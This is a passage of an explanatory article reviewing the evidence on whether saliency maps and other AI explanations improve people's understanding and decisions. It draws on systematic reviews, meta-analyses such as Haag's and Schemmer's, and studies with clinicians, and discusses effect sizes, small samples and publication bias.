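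The researchers drew all the displays by hand as illustrations, and the surgeons didn't perform any task with them, so the survey measured only preferences. The surgeons rated how far they agreed that each display helped them understand how the AI works. The certainty map again scored highest, with 4.00 against 3.62 for the saliency map, although it shows only how sure the AI is, not how it found the outlines.

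## What systematic reviews of the studies found

Systematic reviews collect every study that meets fixed criteria to look for a pattern in conflicting results. Some count how often each outcome occurred, while others, called meta-analyses, combine the results into an average effect. Müller's review, the most detailed one on saliency maps, counts outcomes. The meta-analyses cover many kinds of explanation and measure how well people make decisions, not how well they predict a model's output.

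### How Müller chose the studies

In February 2024, Müller started with studies she already knew, then searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and two other databases, and followed citations from the papers she found. She ended up with 68 studies from 52 publications. Each study had to use a real neural network and a real attribution method on images, and measure how well people performed a task.

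She excluded text, tables and simulated explanations, as well as ratings and measures of how people think the model works. She counted predicting a model's answers as a task, so the review covers simulatability. She set no minimum quality standard because she wanted to include as many different conditions as possible.

At least 61.8% of the studies tested laypeople, and 8.8% tested experts in the subject of the images. Grad-CAM was by far the most common attribution method, used in 57.4% of the studies.

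### Benefits, null results and costs

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with a baseline that had no explanation.

| Outcome of adding maps | Share of the 47 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 55.3% | 26 |
| Some null result | 70.2% | 33 |
| Some cost | 29.8% | 14 |

The percentages add up to 155% because one study can report several outcomes. For example, a study in which maps made people more accurate but slower would count once as a benefit and once as a drawback. At least 12 studies must have reported both a benefit and a null result, since 26 and 33 add up to 12 more than 47.

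The 55.3% is therefore not a success rate. As Müller points out, a study that found a large benefit overall and a small harm in one condition adds equally to both rows. A null result may also mean that the study was too small. If maps always helped by half a standard deviation, about half of experiments with 30 people per group would still find no significant difference.

Some of the reported benefits may also be due to chance. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and without one, a reported benefit can be just a slightly higher average.

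### When maps helped

When Müller compared results across studies, people's performance depended most on the task and surprisingly little on the explanation method. Changing the method, whether from one attribution method to another or from maps to another kind of explanation, affected performance in 52.9% of the studies, more often than any other factor. But this count exaggerates the importance of the method and understates that of the task, because researchers varied the method in most studies and rarely gave people more than one task.

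One review concluded that saliency maps help when people need to know where the relevant features are and can work out the rest themselves. The maps helped people learn to tell similar species apart and notice that a classifier relies on the background. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map highlighted the important pieces and helped them choose better moves. Two other kinds highlighted too few or too many positions and made their play worse. Maps didn't help people understand why a classifier confused two similar-looking classes, and they rarely improved ordinary image classification, whether the images were easy or difficult.

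According to Müller, the evidence that saliency maps help people is most consistent for finding biases. She cites eight publications, but several can't show that maps are better than answers alone. Two report interviews or observations of developers, the original wolf experiment tested the same students twice, and the 2020 study of faulty dog classifiers showed maps to everyone. Experiments with a separate answer-only group, such as the later wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, provide stronger support.

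The effect of maps also depended on whether the model was right. When people had to predict or evaluate the model, maps mostly helped with its wrong answers, but when people had to classify the images themselves, maps helped only with its right ones. Müller finds this plausible because a map should reveal that the model is doing something odd in the first kind of task and point to useful evidence in the second. The first pattern had exceptions, including the foxes. In the abstract of the journal version, Müller says that the model's accuracy strongly affected the results but doesn't give a direction.

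Maps can also make people trust the wrong answers. In one study that Müller describes, people who saw maps agreed more often with the model's low-confidence predictions, and less often with its high-confidence ones, than people who saw no maps.

Distorting the maps usually made little difference to performance in the studies Müller reviewed. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which shifting the highlighting reduced people's performance almost to chance. But their task was almost impossible without knowing where to look, and Müller suspects that a map's accuracy matters in exactly this kind of task. She mentions a study of visual quality control in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none. It fell outside her review because it used simulated explanations.

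### Maps against other explanations

Twenty-five studies compared ordinary saliency maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 19 of them and better in four. Maps combined with information about what the model had recognised, such as similar image patches from the training data, did better than ordinary maps in every study that tested such a combination.

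These comparisons probably make ordinary maps look worse than they are. About half of the 52 publications were papers presenting a new technique, with a user study added. Researchers who invent an explanation method have a reason to choose a task that suits it, and Müller warns that many such studies are designed to show off the new method rather than compare methods neutrally.

The results also depended on what the maps were compared with. Even when people already had the model's confidence score, adding a map improved their performance in some studies, but in others it made no difference or made it worse.

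### Pooled effects on decisions

A meta-analysis has to put results from different tasks on a common scale. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation $s$ of people's scores:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

If people with explanations average 73% and people with only the model's answer average 72%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then $g$ is 0.1. (Hedges' $g$, the version used here, also includes a small correction for small samples.)

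Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles in which people classified something, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles, including some of the same ones. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

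| Meta-analysis | People with explanations compared with | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | People with the model's answer | 999 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | People with the model's answer | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Unaided people | 5,083 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | Unaided people | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

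People with a model's answer and an explanation did much better than unaided people, but hardly better than people who had only the answer. Schemmer and colleagues found no significant effect of adding the explanation. Haag found a significant effect, but mainly because he had more data, as the two estimates are almost the same. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

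The 2022 result provides very little evidence about saliency maps in particular. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, and neither of the two articles on images in their review tested a saliency map. Only four of their 11 comparisons between explanations and the answer alone involved highlighted words or the importance of table columns. Three came from one study of toxic online comments, with effects between −0.09 and 0.01. The fourth had an effect of −0.49, but only nine people saw the explanation, and the interval runs from −1.43 to 0.45.

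Haag analysed attribution separately, combining images, text and tables. Compared with showing the model's answer alone, attribution had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). The effect was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change to change the answer. The three didn't differ significantly. This doesn't contradict Müller's finding that maps usually do worse than other explanations, because most of her comparisons tested maps and other explanations within the same study, and many measured how well people could predict the model.

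The average effect can be close to zero even if explanations help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's data, most of the variation came from five unusual comparisons. Without them, the average effect was almost unchanged at 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), and results were fairly similar across the remaining studies.

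Neither meta-analysis measures understanding directly. Haag left out 15 reports because participants had to predict the model's answers, and others because people saw explanations only during training. These designs come closest to testing whether people learned how a model works. The small improvement in people's decisions could come entirely from accepting more of the model's right answers.

### Newer results with generative AI

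An October 2026 meta-analysis seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61), and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

But this finding comes from comparing different experiments. Those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The gain is measured against people working without AI, while Haag's small effect is measured against people who saw only the AI's answer, so the two results don't conflict. Explanations from generative AI are also usually in words, so the finding may not apply to saliency maps.

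People working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that feedback could change this. In a reanalysis of 74 earlier studies, explanations were associated with people and AI together outperforming the better of the two alone if people also learned the correct outcomes, and with doing worse if they didn't. That would fit the lessons on birds and butterflies, where learners got feedback after their guesses. However, only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it.

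### Reviews of studies with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of medical images, 37 of which used attribution methods. Of the 34 that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, it classified 23 as showing a positive effect, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative. These results look much more positive than Müller's for image classification.

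The difference may come from the baseline, because the review included comparisons with clinicians who had no AI help. In one study it cites as showing a positive effect, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a SmoothGrad map. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the map added only 0.8 points, which wasn't significant.

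*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* is a review that covers explanations of all kinds. Of 13 studies of clinicians' performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

Ud Din and colleagues report that explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. But many of these studies measured understanding by asking clinicians how clear the explanations were. One study tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of model output and found that what they actually understood often differed from what they thought they had understood.

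### Small samples and unpublished results

Most experiments are far too small to detect an effect as small as the one Haag found. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. The age-guessing experiment, one of the largest on saliency maps, had about 83 per group. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies with a median of 10 clinicians. They rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

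Small studies can bias a meta-analysis if researchers publish only the favourable ones. By chance, some small experiments will greatly overestimate an effect and others will underestimate it. If the underestimates stay unpublished, the small studies in the meta-analysis will show larger effects on average than the big ones. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found it for the gains over unaided people, so their estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

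Haag's test is reassuring but can't rule out publication bias. He also had to leave out eight reports because their authors didn't supply the necessary standard deviations. Publication bias may be less severe in research on explanations than in many other subjects, since a finding that a popular method doesn't help is interesting enough to publish. This applies less to papers presenting a new method, because their authors have little reason to include a user study in which it failed.

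Study quality had a clearer effect on the results. Haag found an advantage over the model's answer alone of 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in studies with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer statistically significant.

Many medical studies of AI don't examine explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side. Only two showed explanations to health workers, and neither checked whether the workers understood them.
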